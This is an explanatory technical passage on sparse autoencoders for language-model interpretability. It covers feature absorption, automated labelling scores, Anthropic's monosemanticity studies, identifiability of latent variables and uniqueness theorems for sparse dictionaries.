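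Real dictionaries move partly in this direction as they grow. In feature splitting, one broad feature, such as punctuation, is replaced by separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stops firing in cases covered by a narrower feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

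The sparsity penalty can be lower when a dictionary combines a general feature with a specific one. Suppose that the network represents "Lily" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for female words and one for this particular name. A dictionary with a feature for each direction reconstructs "Lily" perfectly using two active features with strengths of 1, so its L1 sum is 2. A dictionary with a single "female and Lily" feature reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for all female words except "Lily", although the network may treat Lily like any other female name.

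Matryoshka autoencoders, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, change the loss to prevent this. They put the dictionary features in a fixed order and require the first part of the list to rebuild the activation without the rest:

L = ‖x − x̂(m1)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m2)‖² + ... + ‖x − x̂(mn)‖²

Here x̂(m1) is the reconstruction from the first m1 features only, and mn is the size of the whole dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five dictionary sizes from 2,048 to 65,536. Suppose a general feature among the first 2,048 fails to fire on "Lily", and the Lily feature comes later. The smallest dictionary then has no active feature to represent the female part of the activation, so its error increases.

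One test of absorption used features for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is known for every word. With an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka dictionaries needed one feature per letter, while BatchTopK dictionaries spread the information over three. However, Matryoshka reconstructions explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer.

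The benefit seems to depend on the task and on how many features are active. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports almost no difference between Matryoshka and BatchTopK when about 400 features are active. Classifiers that used a single dictionary feature reached an accuracy of 0.772 with Matryoshka and 0.770 with BatchTopK, and with five features BatchTopK was slightly ahead. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the nested loss does not guarantee the same features in every training run.

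### Labels and what their scores miss

Training produces directions and strengths but doesn't label the features. A person can look at the texts on which a feature fires and guess what they have in common, but can't do this for millions of features, so researchers use a language model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) first ran dictionaries on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 short excerpts for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a brief description.

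A second model, the scorer, then uses only the description to predict where the feature fires in new text. In simulation, the oldest version of this test, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, the scorer identifies which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with certain tokens marked and classifies the marks as correctly or incorrectly placed. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama cost about $600 to $700 by detection or fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation. Fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

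A feature's label often scores too high because it is tested only on the feature's strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues found that when a feature for Arabic script was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but predicted weak activations badly. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range covered more cases, but some were too vague to be useful. Errors on weak activations matter less because strong activations usually have more influence on the output, but a label that fits only the strongest examples is still incomplete.

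A description can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly because it covered every case where the feature fired, and the many other uses of "stop", where the feature did not fire, counted little toward the score. The problem gets worse in wide dictionaries, where features are more specific.

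A feature can also fail to fire on text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones, then counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, close to the 83% for texts that did, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures.

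These 82 features are 6% of the well-labelled ones, but the true share may be higher. Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that did not fire reliably on short excerpts, which removed about four-fifths of their sample and probably favoured simple features. For someone using a "harmful request" feature as an alarm, a missed request is the most serious error, and the usual label score would not reveal it.

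Some features have no simple description based on the input. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no obvious common theme. Its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore also scored descriptions by how well each one matched the text the model generated after they intervened on the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test.

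The scores are also unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly while changing the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions or the wording. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. When they drew new examples from the same source, this share was about zero for simulation in both language models they studied, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest-scoring in another.

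Average scores over a whole dictionary were much steadier. A large gap between two groups of features can therefore be real even if the score of any single feature is unreliable. But the differences between autoencoder variants were small, and which variant scored higher depended on the scoring method. A slightly higher average label score is thus weak evidence that one variant finds more understandable features than another, particularly when the scores come from different papers.

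### The two Anthropic studies

Much of the interest in sparse autoencoders goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, about the simplest model they did not already understand. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096. Of those 4,096 features, 168 never fired on 100 million test examples, and another 292 fired so rarely that the researchers left them out.

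One of the researchers then rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores ran up to 14 and reflected how confident and specific his interpretation was, and whether it fitted both the active tokens and the feature's effect on the model's next word. He rated examples from the whole range of activation strengths, not just the strongest. The median score was 12 for the dictionary features and 0 for the neurons, meaning he could not even form a guess about the typical neuron.

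Automated tests also favoured features over neurons. Given a description of a feature, Anthropic's model Claude predicted which tokens the feature would make more likely. Its average accuracy was 74%, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. This is stronger evidence than accurate predictions of where features fire, because the autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output. In tests of predicting where features fire, however, a dictionary trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median score than the one trained on the real model, mainly because many of its features responded to a single token and were easy to describe.

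The dictionary found an Arabic feature that did not correspond to any single neuron. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model write Arabic script. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic feature.

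Bricken and colleagues were less sure how much of the model they had explained. When the reconstruction replaced the layer's real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. These percentages make the reconstruction look better than it is, because the comparison is with a model without the layer. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 preserved 98.2% of performance by a similar measure, but the model with the reconstruction predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

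*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, answering the objection that the first study's one-layer model might be a special case. It trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead features rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features.

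Many of the features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature fired on errors in computer code. It responded to division by zero and to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Increasing its activation made the model report an error in correct code.

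Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the dictionary features simply matched individual neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. In an automated comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were significantly easier to interpret on average. Some of this advantage could come from sparsity alone, since a unit that seldom fires has fewer examples to explain. Paulo and colleagues tested this in other models by counting only the most active neurons on each token. The neurons' interpretability scores improved but stayed well below those of the dictionary features.

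The second study showed that the method still produces understandable features in a large commercial model, and that some of these features influence the model's output. It did not show that the list of features was complete or that the features capture how the model computes its answers, and Templeton and colleagues say they had no rigorous way to test this.

### Open dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are proprietary. OpenAI published a tool for browsing the features of its GPT-4 dictionary, but the autoencoders it released were for GPT-2 Small. Most outside research therefore uses smaller dictionaries for open models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection contains some of the largest of these, including 29 dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with between 65,000 and 1 million features each. Paulo and colleagues published automated descriptions of the features in dictionaries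 for Gemma 2 9B (131,000 features) and Llama 3.1 8B (262,000 features).

The widest of these dictionaries is not necessarily the best to use. Tian and colleagues compared the Gemma Scope dictionaries and found that features in the wider ones fired less reliably on texts resembling the features' own examples. The share of features too rare or too unstable to test rose from 51% in the dictionaries with 65,000 features to 79% in those with 1 million.

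## What latent variables let a learner identify

Dictionary features are candidates for latent variables, the hidden quantities on which observed data or behaviour depend. A researcher could describe a system without latent variables by listing its output for every input. Latent variables are useful if they make the description shorter or easier to learn. They explain a particular system only if something distinguishes them from other sets of variables that would describe it equally well.

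### Twenty bits and two hidden factors

Suppose a system receives 20 bits and returns 0 or 1. A full table of its behaviour has 2^20 rows, or 1,048,576. Suppose also that the output depends on the input only through two binary factors, A and B. A is 1 if a certain set of positions contains an odd number of ones, and B is 1 if a different set does. The output is 1 if both factors are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a table of the output in terms of A and B has four rows.

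A learner that can compute A and B needs fewer examples because it can treat inputs with the same values of A and B as equivalent. Each combination of A and B covers 262,144 inputs with the same output, so one example reveals the output for a quarter of all inputs. The learner needs about eight random examples on average to see all four combinations. Filling in the full table without using A and B takes about 15 million on average, because many random examples repeat rows already seen.

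A learner with the wrong factors can't learn to predict the output correctly every time. Suppose it has the correct A but replaces B with an unrelated factor. When A is 1, the output is 1 half the time regardless of the false factor's value, so even the best guess is wrong on half of these inputs. Since A is 1 on half of all inputs, the error rate stays at 25% however many examples the learner sees. Learning the full table is slow but doesn't limit accuracy in this way.

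Usually the learner also has to find the factors. There are 2^20 sets of positions, so specifying one factor takes 20 bits. Two factors and the four-row table take 44 bits, compared with 1,048,576 for the full table. About 3,500 random examples are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that every description of this form that fits them all is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. This follows from a standard counting argument in learning theory. Finding a description that fits may still require searching through all 2^44 (about 18 trillion) of them.

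Labels for the factors make the problem much easier. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) gives an exact formula for the probability that n random examples determine a rule of this kind. If each example comes with the value of A, the probability that the examples determine A is 29% with 20 examples and 99.9% with 30.

All these savings depend on restricting what counts as a factor. If A could be any yes-or-no function of the input, specifying it would take one bit for each of the 2^20 inputs. Two such factors would take twice as many bits as the table they were supposed to replace.

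### Learning with hidden factors

Arnal, Berenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Hidden Factorial Structure*, study a more general case, in which inputs and outputs both consist of several factors that the learner doesn't know. Each output factor depends on only some of the input factors. For example, the language of the next word in a text depends on the language of the words before it, but perhaps not on their sentiment. The probability of output y given input x is then a product of smaller terms:

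p(y|x) = p(y1|pa1) × p(y2|pa2) × ... × p(yℓ|paℓ)

Here ℓ is the number of output factors, and pa1 is the set of input factors that the first output factor depends on. Suppose each input has 12 binary factors and each output has four factors with eight values each, so there are 4,096 possible inputs and 4,096 possible outputs. If each output factor depends on two input factors, the first term needs a table for only four input combinations and eight output values.

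Arnal and colleagues prove that such a structure reduces the size of models that give every input and output a vector and compute probabilities from the products of these vectors. Without any structure, the vectors may need 4,096 dimensions, but in this example 16 are enough. However, a compact representation is not evidence that meaningful factors exist, because they also construct distributions that need at most three dimensions but don't split into factors at all.

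The factors also reduce the amount of data. To learn an arbitrary distribution to within an error ε, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to |X||Y|/ε², where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of possible inputs and outputs. With hidden factors, Arnal and colleagues replace |X||Y| with

χ = ℓ²(log ℓ + the size of the largest small table)

In the example, χ is about 530, while |X||Y| is almost 17 million. The learner doesn't have to know the factors in advance, but the proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that every incorrect way of splitting the data into factors gives a noticeably wrong distribution.

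The theorem also applies only when ε is very small, less than about 1/20,000 in this example. At that accuracy, the formula requires far more examples than there are input-output pairs, unless its unspecified constant is tiny. The proof therefore shows that hidden factors reduce the number of examples needed for high accuracy, but not that a learner can succeed without seeing most of the input-output pairs.

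Experiments with small neural networks suggest a larger benefit. Arnal and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the networks learned faster when χ was smaller. When the networks were given the exact probabilities for every input, vectors with at least as many dimensions as the theory requires brought the error down almost to the limit of computer precision.

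If a network learns a separate vector for each input, the vector of an input that never appears in training keeps its random starting values. To test predictions on new inputs, the researchers therefore gave the network input vectors that were already sums of one vector per factor. After training on 90% of the inputs, networks predicted the outputs for the rest more accurately when each output factor depended on fewer input factors. These experiments measured prediction error and did not look for the factors in the networks' activations, so they don't show whether gradient descent produces representations of such factors.

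### Predicting latent variables instead of tokens

Factors can also form a hierarchy, as when words form phrases and phrases form clauses. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, analyse an artificial language with L hidden levels of v symbols each. Each hidden symbol can expand into any of m short strings of symbols from the level below, and the lowest hidden level expands into the visible text. Strings that come from the same hidden symbol are synonyms, because swapping them leaves everything above them unchanged.

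A learner can identify synonyms, meaning strings that stand for the same hidden symbol, from the text around them. Suppose the next symbol is 1 70% of the time after "01" or "10", but only 20% of the time after "00" or "11". The learner can then treat the first two strings as one hidden symbol and the last two as another. This works if synonyms have the same effect on the rest of the text and different hidden symbols have different effects.

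The higher levels are harder to learn from visible tokens. Each expansion between a hidden symbol and the token it helps predict adds random variation, which multiplies the number of examples needed to detect the remaining correlation by m. A learner that predicts tokens needs on the order of vm^(L+1) examples to learn all the levels below the top. If the learner instead replaces each string with its hidden symbol and predicts hidden symbols from one another, every level is as easy to learn as the first. Korchinski and colleagues prove that a clustering algorithm of this kind needs on the order of vm³ examples, apart from logarithmic factors.

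With 16 symbols, eight expansions and four levels, vm^(L+1) is 524,288 and vm³ is 8,192. With ten levels, vm^(L+1) rises to 137 billion, while vm³ stays the same. The proof assumes that all valid strings are about equally common, that different hidden symbols have clearly different surroundings, and that the clustering step tolerates small errors.

Networks trained by gradient descent showed the same advantage. The number of examples that a purpose-built network needed grew roughly as m^2.9. For data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict the activations of a slowly updated copy of itself, the number grew as m^2.8. For transformers of matching size that predicted masked tokens, it grew faster, as m^(L+1). The theory is less complete for data2vec than for the clustering algorithm because it assumes that gradient descent picks up any correlation strong enough to detect.

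Korchinski and colleagues also examined the data2vec network's activations. Replacing strings with synonyms changed the activations less than switching to an unrelated text, and this held at all three hidden levels below the top. The network had therefore learned something close to the hidden symbols without any labels. However, the language is much simpler than a natural one, because each string has only one possible parent symbol and every text has the same tree structure.

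A learner cannot recover the top symbol from the text alone. All top symbols are equally likely, and nothing outside the string a top symbol produces depends on which symbol produced it, so the learner can't tell from the data which strings come from the same symbol. Class labels for the texts would supply this information.

### Comparing classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove how far class labels alone can identify hidden concepts. In their model, each observation x comes from a list of concepts z through an unknown smooth function f, so x = f(z). The learner knows the class of each observation, such as "shark" or "turtle", but not the concepts or which classes depend on them. Take three concepts and four classes:

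| Concept | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| z2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| z3 | yes | no | yes | no |

Class 1 involves z1, and class 3 involves only the other two concepts, so comparing the two classes isolates z1. Similar comparisons isolate z2 and z3, because class 1 lacks only z2 and class 4 lacks only z3. Zheng and colleagues call the general condition structural diversity. For each concept, at least one class must involve it, and one or more other classes must lack it but together involve every other concept.

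Under this condition and several technical ones, a model recovers every concept that varies between classes if it reproduces the distribution of observations in each class and has no more class-concept connections than the true model. The model may recover the concepts in a different order and on a different scale, and the change of scale can be nonlinear, as when the model represents a square's size by its area instead of its side length.

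If structural diversity holds only for some concepts, comparing pairs of classes can still separate the concepts that belong to one class from those that belong to the other. Concepts that always occur together remain mixed. For example, if every dog breed is furry and barks, comparing breeds cannot separate "furry" from "barks".

The function f must also be invertible, so that each observation corresponds to only one combination of concepts. This requirement excludes superposition in its general form, because a smooth invertible function cannot fit more independently varying concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The theorem also assumes that the learner has unlimited data and finds the best model, but training may not find it.

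In tests on synthetic data, the recovered concepts matched the true ones better when the data met the conditions. Zheng and colleagues also trained models on images. In pictures of pullovers, changing one recovered variable altered sleeve length, and changing another altered shoulder width. The image results are weaker evidence, because nobody knows the true concepts and the researchers named the variables by looking at the pictures. Some concepts in a dataset of human faces remained mixed together.

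### Translating between two learners

Two learners can make the same predictions with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner, Alice, can be sure that her latent variable is a function of whatever latent variable another learner, Bob, uses. Both observe the same two quantities, X1 and X2, and agree on the probability of every combination of their values. The answer depends on two conditions:

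- **Mediation:** once the value of the latent variable is known, X1 gives no further information about X2.
- **Redundancy:** either X1 or X2 alone is enough to work out the value of the latent variable.

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, when both learners' variables satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy.

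Alice can compute a natural latent from X1 or from X2, and the two answers always agree. Once Bob's variable is fixed, X1 and X2 are independent, so the two answers are independent too. Independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. For the other half of the proof, Bob could use X1 as his latent variable, because it satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must then be a function of X1, and by the same argument it must be a function of X2.

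Temperature is a typical example. Two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either part reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the motion of molecules in one part gives no further information about the motion of molecules in the other. If Bob's variable contained both the temperature and the exact state of the first part, Alice could still extract the temperature from it. But if Alice's variable contained both and Bob's contained only the temperature, she could not recover hers from his.

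The theorem also has an approximate form. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, leaving about 0.06 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, the bias must also almost determine which came up more often.

The coin's bias is a harder case, because either batch gives a good estimate but not the exact value. *Stochastic* natural latents allow this kind of uncertainty. The 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argued that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, an ordinary one also exists with a comparable error. One step of the proof was invalid, but a new, computer-checked proof followed in 2026. Its first version allowed the error to grow by a factor of 1,771, and later work reduced the factor to 96.

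Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Suppose X1 and X2 are bits that agree 90% of the time. Only a constant can be worked out with certainty from either bit alone, and a constant doesn't explain why they agree. Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that some function translates Bob's variable into Alice's. If Bob is a neural network, this function could be too complicated for a linear probe to find.

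### Many explanations for one network

The 20-bit example can also be described with a different pair of factors. Let C be 1 when A and B differ. Like A and B, C depends on whether a certain set of positions contains an odd number of ones. "A and not C" always gives the same output as "A and B", and it is an equally short description. To choose between the two descriptions, a researcher would have to look at how the system computes its output.

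Examining a network's internals does not always show which algorithm it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, then returns 1 if only the former is true. Another checks whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is, then returns 1 if either is true.

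Researchers often test such an algorithm with interchange interventions. Suppose the first algorithm runs on the input (0, 0), but a researcher replaces the value of its "at least one" variable with the value from the input (1, 1). The output becomes 1, although the correct answer for both inputs is 0. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, using the activations thought to represent this variable, and checks whether the network also outputs 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

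Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough that they could test every subset of its neurons. They found two different algorithms that both matched the network perfectly, each in several places. They then reversed the order, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons. Several parts computed XOR perfectly, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations.

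An XOR network has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out wrong explanations. Larger tasks might leave fewer candidates, but the usual tests do not guarantee that only one remains. Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control the network. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence.

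Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes meaningless if researchers can translate activations into an algorithm's variables in any way they like. They prove that if any invertible function can serve as the translation, then under mild assumptions every algorithm with the right outputs matches the network perfectly. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that a layer's activations can be set to produce any output.

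Under these assumptions, an unrestricted translation can identify the input from the activation and run the algorithm itself. When a researcher changes one of the algorithm's variables, the translation can select an activation that makes the network return the required output. The translation then implements the algorithm, with almost no contribution from the network.

In practice, trained translations can pass the interchange test even when the network cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Nonlinear translations reached 100% accuracy on the interchange test for language models with random weights. In a simpler task, accuracy on random networks exceeded 80%. An earlier finding that the algorithm was easier to locate in the network's first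 layer no longer held with more powerful translations.

### Restricting the vocabulary

An explanation is informative only if its vocabulary could have failed to fit. In the 20-bit example, there are 2^44 descriptions of the permitted form. The probability that even one description with an error rate of at least 10% fits all 400 random examples is less than 1 in 100,000. If the factors can be arbitrary functions, many bad descriptions always fit, because they can copy the observed outputs and be wrong on every other input. Sutter and colleagues' result is an extreme case of this problem.

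For neural networks, researchers usually require the translation to be linear. Sutter and colleagues' proof does not apply to linear translations, but these can miss real variables that a network represents in other ways, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. A researcher can allow more complex translations and test them on a network with random weights, much as Hewitt and Liang tested probes on random labels. If an equally simple translation works on the random network, the match is little evidence of what the trained network has learned. Sutter and colleagues found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so a translation's complexity can be informative even when it isn't required to be linear.

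Requiring simple translations still doesn't make the variables unique. The factors A and C are as simple as A and B, and Méloux and colleagues found several explanations by matching variables to small groups of neurons. Linear features aren't unique either. If an activation is the sum of two features with strengths z1 and z2, it can also be written as a sum along two other directions, with strengths z1 + z2 and z1 − z2.

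The results that identify latent variables all add a condition that separates one variable from another. Korchinski and colleagues require different hidden symbols to have different surroundings, Zheng and colleagues require classes that lack one concept but involve the others, and Wentworth and Lorell require each of two observations to determine the variable. Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity instead. When only one of the two features is active, sparsity favours the original description because it needs one nonzero strength and the mixed description needs two. Whether this preference is enough to determine a whole dictionary depends on further conditions on the features and the data.

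## When activations determine a unique dictionary

When features are sparse and occur in enough different combinations, activations can determine the whole dictionary, even if it has more features than the layer has dimensions. Suppose every activation is a sum of fixed directions a1, a2, ..., am, each multiplied by a strength, and at most k of the strengths are nonzero on any input. We start with the easier problem of finding the strengths when the directions are already known.

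### Sparse codes in a known dictionary

Suppose a layer has three dimensions and four features, whose directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1). The activation (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two directions and also of the last two. If two features can be active at once, no decoder can determine which pair produced this activation. If only one feature is ever active at a time, the activation identifies it, because no two of the directions lie along the same line.

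The property that matters here is the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with nonzero weights equals zero. In the example, a1 + a2 − a3 − a4 = 0 and no smaller set is dependent, so the spark is 4. Now suppose that two different lists of strengths, z and w, produce the same activation, and that each has at most k nonzero entries. Subtracting one from the other gives

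(z1 − w1)a1 + (z2 − w2)a2 + ... + (zm − wm)am = 0

Suppose an activation has two different codes, or lists of strengths for the dictionary's directions, each with at most k nonzero strengths. Subtracting one code from the other gives a weighted sum of directions that equals zero. At most 2k of its weights are nonzero, so some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. If the spark is greater than 2k, no such set exists, so each activation has at most one code with k or fewer nonzero strengths.

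*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every choice of directions meets this condition if the layer has at least 2k dimensions. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could therefore have unique codes with up to 2,048 active features, however many features the dictionary contains. Checking a particular dictionary is much harder. The number of sets to test grows very quickly and the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. Finding the code is also hard in general, because it requires a search through combinations of directions (Donoho and Elad, 2003, *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*).

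A large spark doesn't protect against small errors. Two nearly parallel directions are independent, but a tiny change in the activation can make one look like the other. The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition that prevents this. *Decoding by Linear Programming*, a paper on recovering sparse signals, uses it to measure how closely the directions behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1 in sparse combinations. If A is the matrix of directions and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the property requires

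(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with few nonzero entries. Uniqueness only needs the lower half, which one can write as ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. If γ is 0.5 and two codes both rebuild an activation to within 0.01, the rebuilt activations differ by at most 0.02, so the codes differ by at most 0.04. Random directions very probably have the property once the layer's width is on the order of k log(m/k), the width that a nonlinear decoder needs.

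### Recovering the directions as well

A sparse autoencoder has to learn both the feature directions and how strongly each feature is active. The activations never determine the order or scale of the features, so a dictionary counts as unique if they determine everything else about it.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) begins with the case in which only one feature is active at a time. Every activation then lies along one of m lines, one for each feature. Any other dictionary of m entries that reconstructs each activation from a single entry must have an entry along every line. No entry can lie along two lines, so the two dictionaries are the same up to the order and scale of their entries. One example of each feature is therefore enough to determine the dictionary.

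If two features are active at a time, the activations lie on planes. Inputs with features 1 and 2 fill the plane through a1 and a2, and inputs with features 1 and 3 fill the plane through a1 and a3. These planes meet only along a1, so the data determine this direction even if feature 1 never occurs alone. With enough examples of each pair of features, a competing dictionary that also uses two entries per activation has to reproduce the same planes. Even if it used many different pairs of entries for one plane, at least one pair would have to cover two or more independent examples, and would therefore span that plane.

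This argument fails for two features that always occur together. Suppose a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0, 1), and both strengths always lie between 1 and 2. The directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) rebuild every activation equally well with nonnegative strengths. For example, (1, 1) is one third of (2, 1) plus one third of (1, 2). Both dictionaries have two features and use at most two at a time, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either. An input with only feature 1 would rule out the second dictionary, which can rebuild (1, 0) only with strengths of 2/3 and −1/3, and negative strengths are not allowed. If the two strengths are always equal, the activations lie on a single line and one feature is enough to rebuild them.

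The classical theorem in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) rules out such cases by requiring at least k + 1 varied examples of every combination of k features. It also places conditions on the competing dictionary, and researchers may be unable to check whether a dictionary they have trained meets them. Hillar and Sommer removed those conditions. They showed that if the true directions have a spark greater than 2k and the strengths are random, k + 1 examples of each combination almost surely make the dictionary unique among all dictionaries of its size and sparsity.

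For 1,000 features with two active at a time, the proofs use about 1.5 million examples. For a million features with ten active, they use about 3 × 10^54, far more than any dataset could contain. Fewer examples may be enough, but theorems that assume this many are far from describing real training data.

Garfinkle and Hillar reduce the number of combinations needed. They require only that, for each feature, the combinations containing it have no other feature in common. For example, if nine features are arranged in a three-by-three grid and each input activates a whole row or column, each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column. Six combinations, out of 84 possible combinations of three, are then enough to identify all nine features. The proof still requires 169 examples of each combination, and this number grows enormously for large dictionaries.

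The theorem also covers small errors and dictionaries with extra entries. If a competing dictionary reconstructs every activation to within a small error ε, its directions match the true ones to within a constant times ε. If the error were too large, two features could merge. For example, a single entry halfway between two perpendicular unit directions reconstructs either one to within 0.71. In the grid example, each extra entry can reduce the number of guaranteed features by one, so a dictionary with 11 entries must still contain at least seven of the nine.

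### The atomic theory

The classical results compare dictionaries of a known size and sparsity, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Peng and colleagues ask whether the true dictionary can still be distinguished from others when both numbers can vary. Their theory starts from one postulate, a stricter form of the linear representation hypothesis. Each activation must exactly equal a weighted sum of M directions of length 1, with nonnegative strengths, at most K of which are nonzero on any input. The directions must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property for combinations of up to 2K directions. They call the features in this dictionary atoms.

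The main theorem also needs a richness condition. For every set of K atoms, the strengths must vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. For K = 2, the pairs of strengths cannot all lie on finitely many lines through the origin, as they would if the two strengths were always equal. Finitely many inputs can never meet the condition when K is 2 or more, because each input's strengths lie on a line through the origin, so finitely many lines contain them all. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many texts, so the condition is an idealisation. It also requires every set of K atoms to occur together, including combinations that make no sense in any text.

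Under these conditions, Peng and colleagues prove three things about any competing dictionary that is also exact and satisfies the same isometry condition at its own level of sparsity:

- It cannot manage with fewer than K active features on every input.
- If it has M features and at most K active, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M features, it needs at least 2K active features on some input.

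The factor of two is the best possible when K is 1. For example, suppose the atoms lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), with one active at a time. A dictionary with only the first two can still reconstruct the third, but it needs two active features instead of one.

The theorem does not rule out a dictionary that is the same size as the atomic one but less sparse. Suppose the atoms lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only one is active at a time. Two directions slightly further apart than the atoms can also reconstruct every activation exactly, if both may be active at once. A researcher who allows too many active features can therefore get mixtures of atoms, even with perfect reconstruction.

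### Why a smaller dictionary needs twice as many active features

The proof matches each atom to a different direction in the competing dictionary. Suppose this dictionary activates at most 2K − 1 features on any input. Because the strengths are rich, for any K atoms there must be a single set of at most 2K − 1 competing directions that can rebuild all their combinations. If no single set were enough, finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces would have to cover all the combinations, which is impossible.

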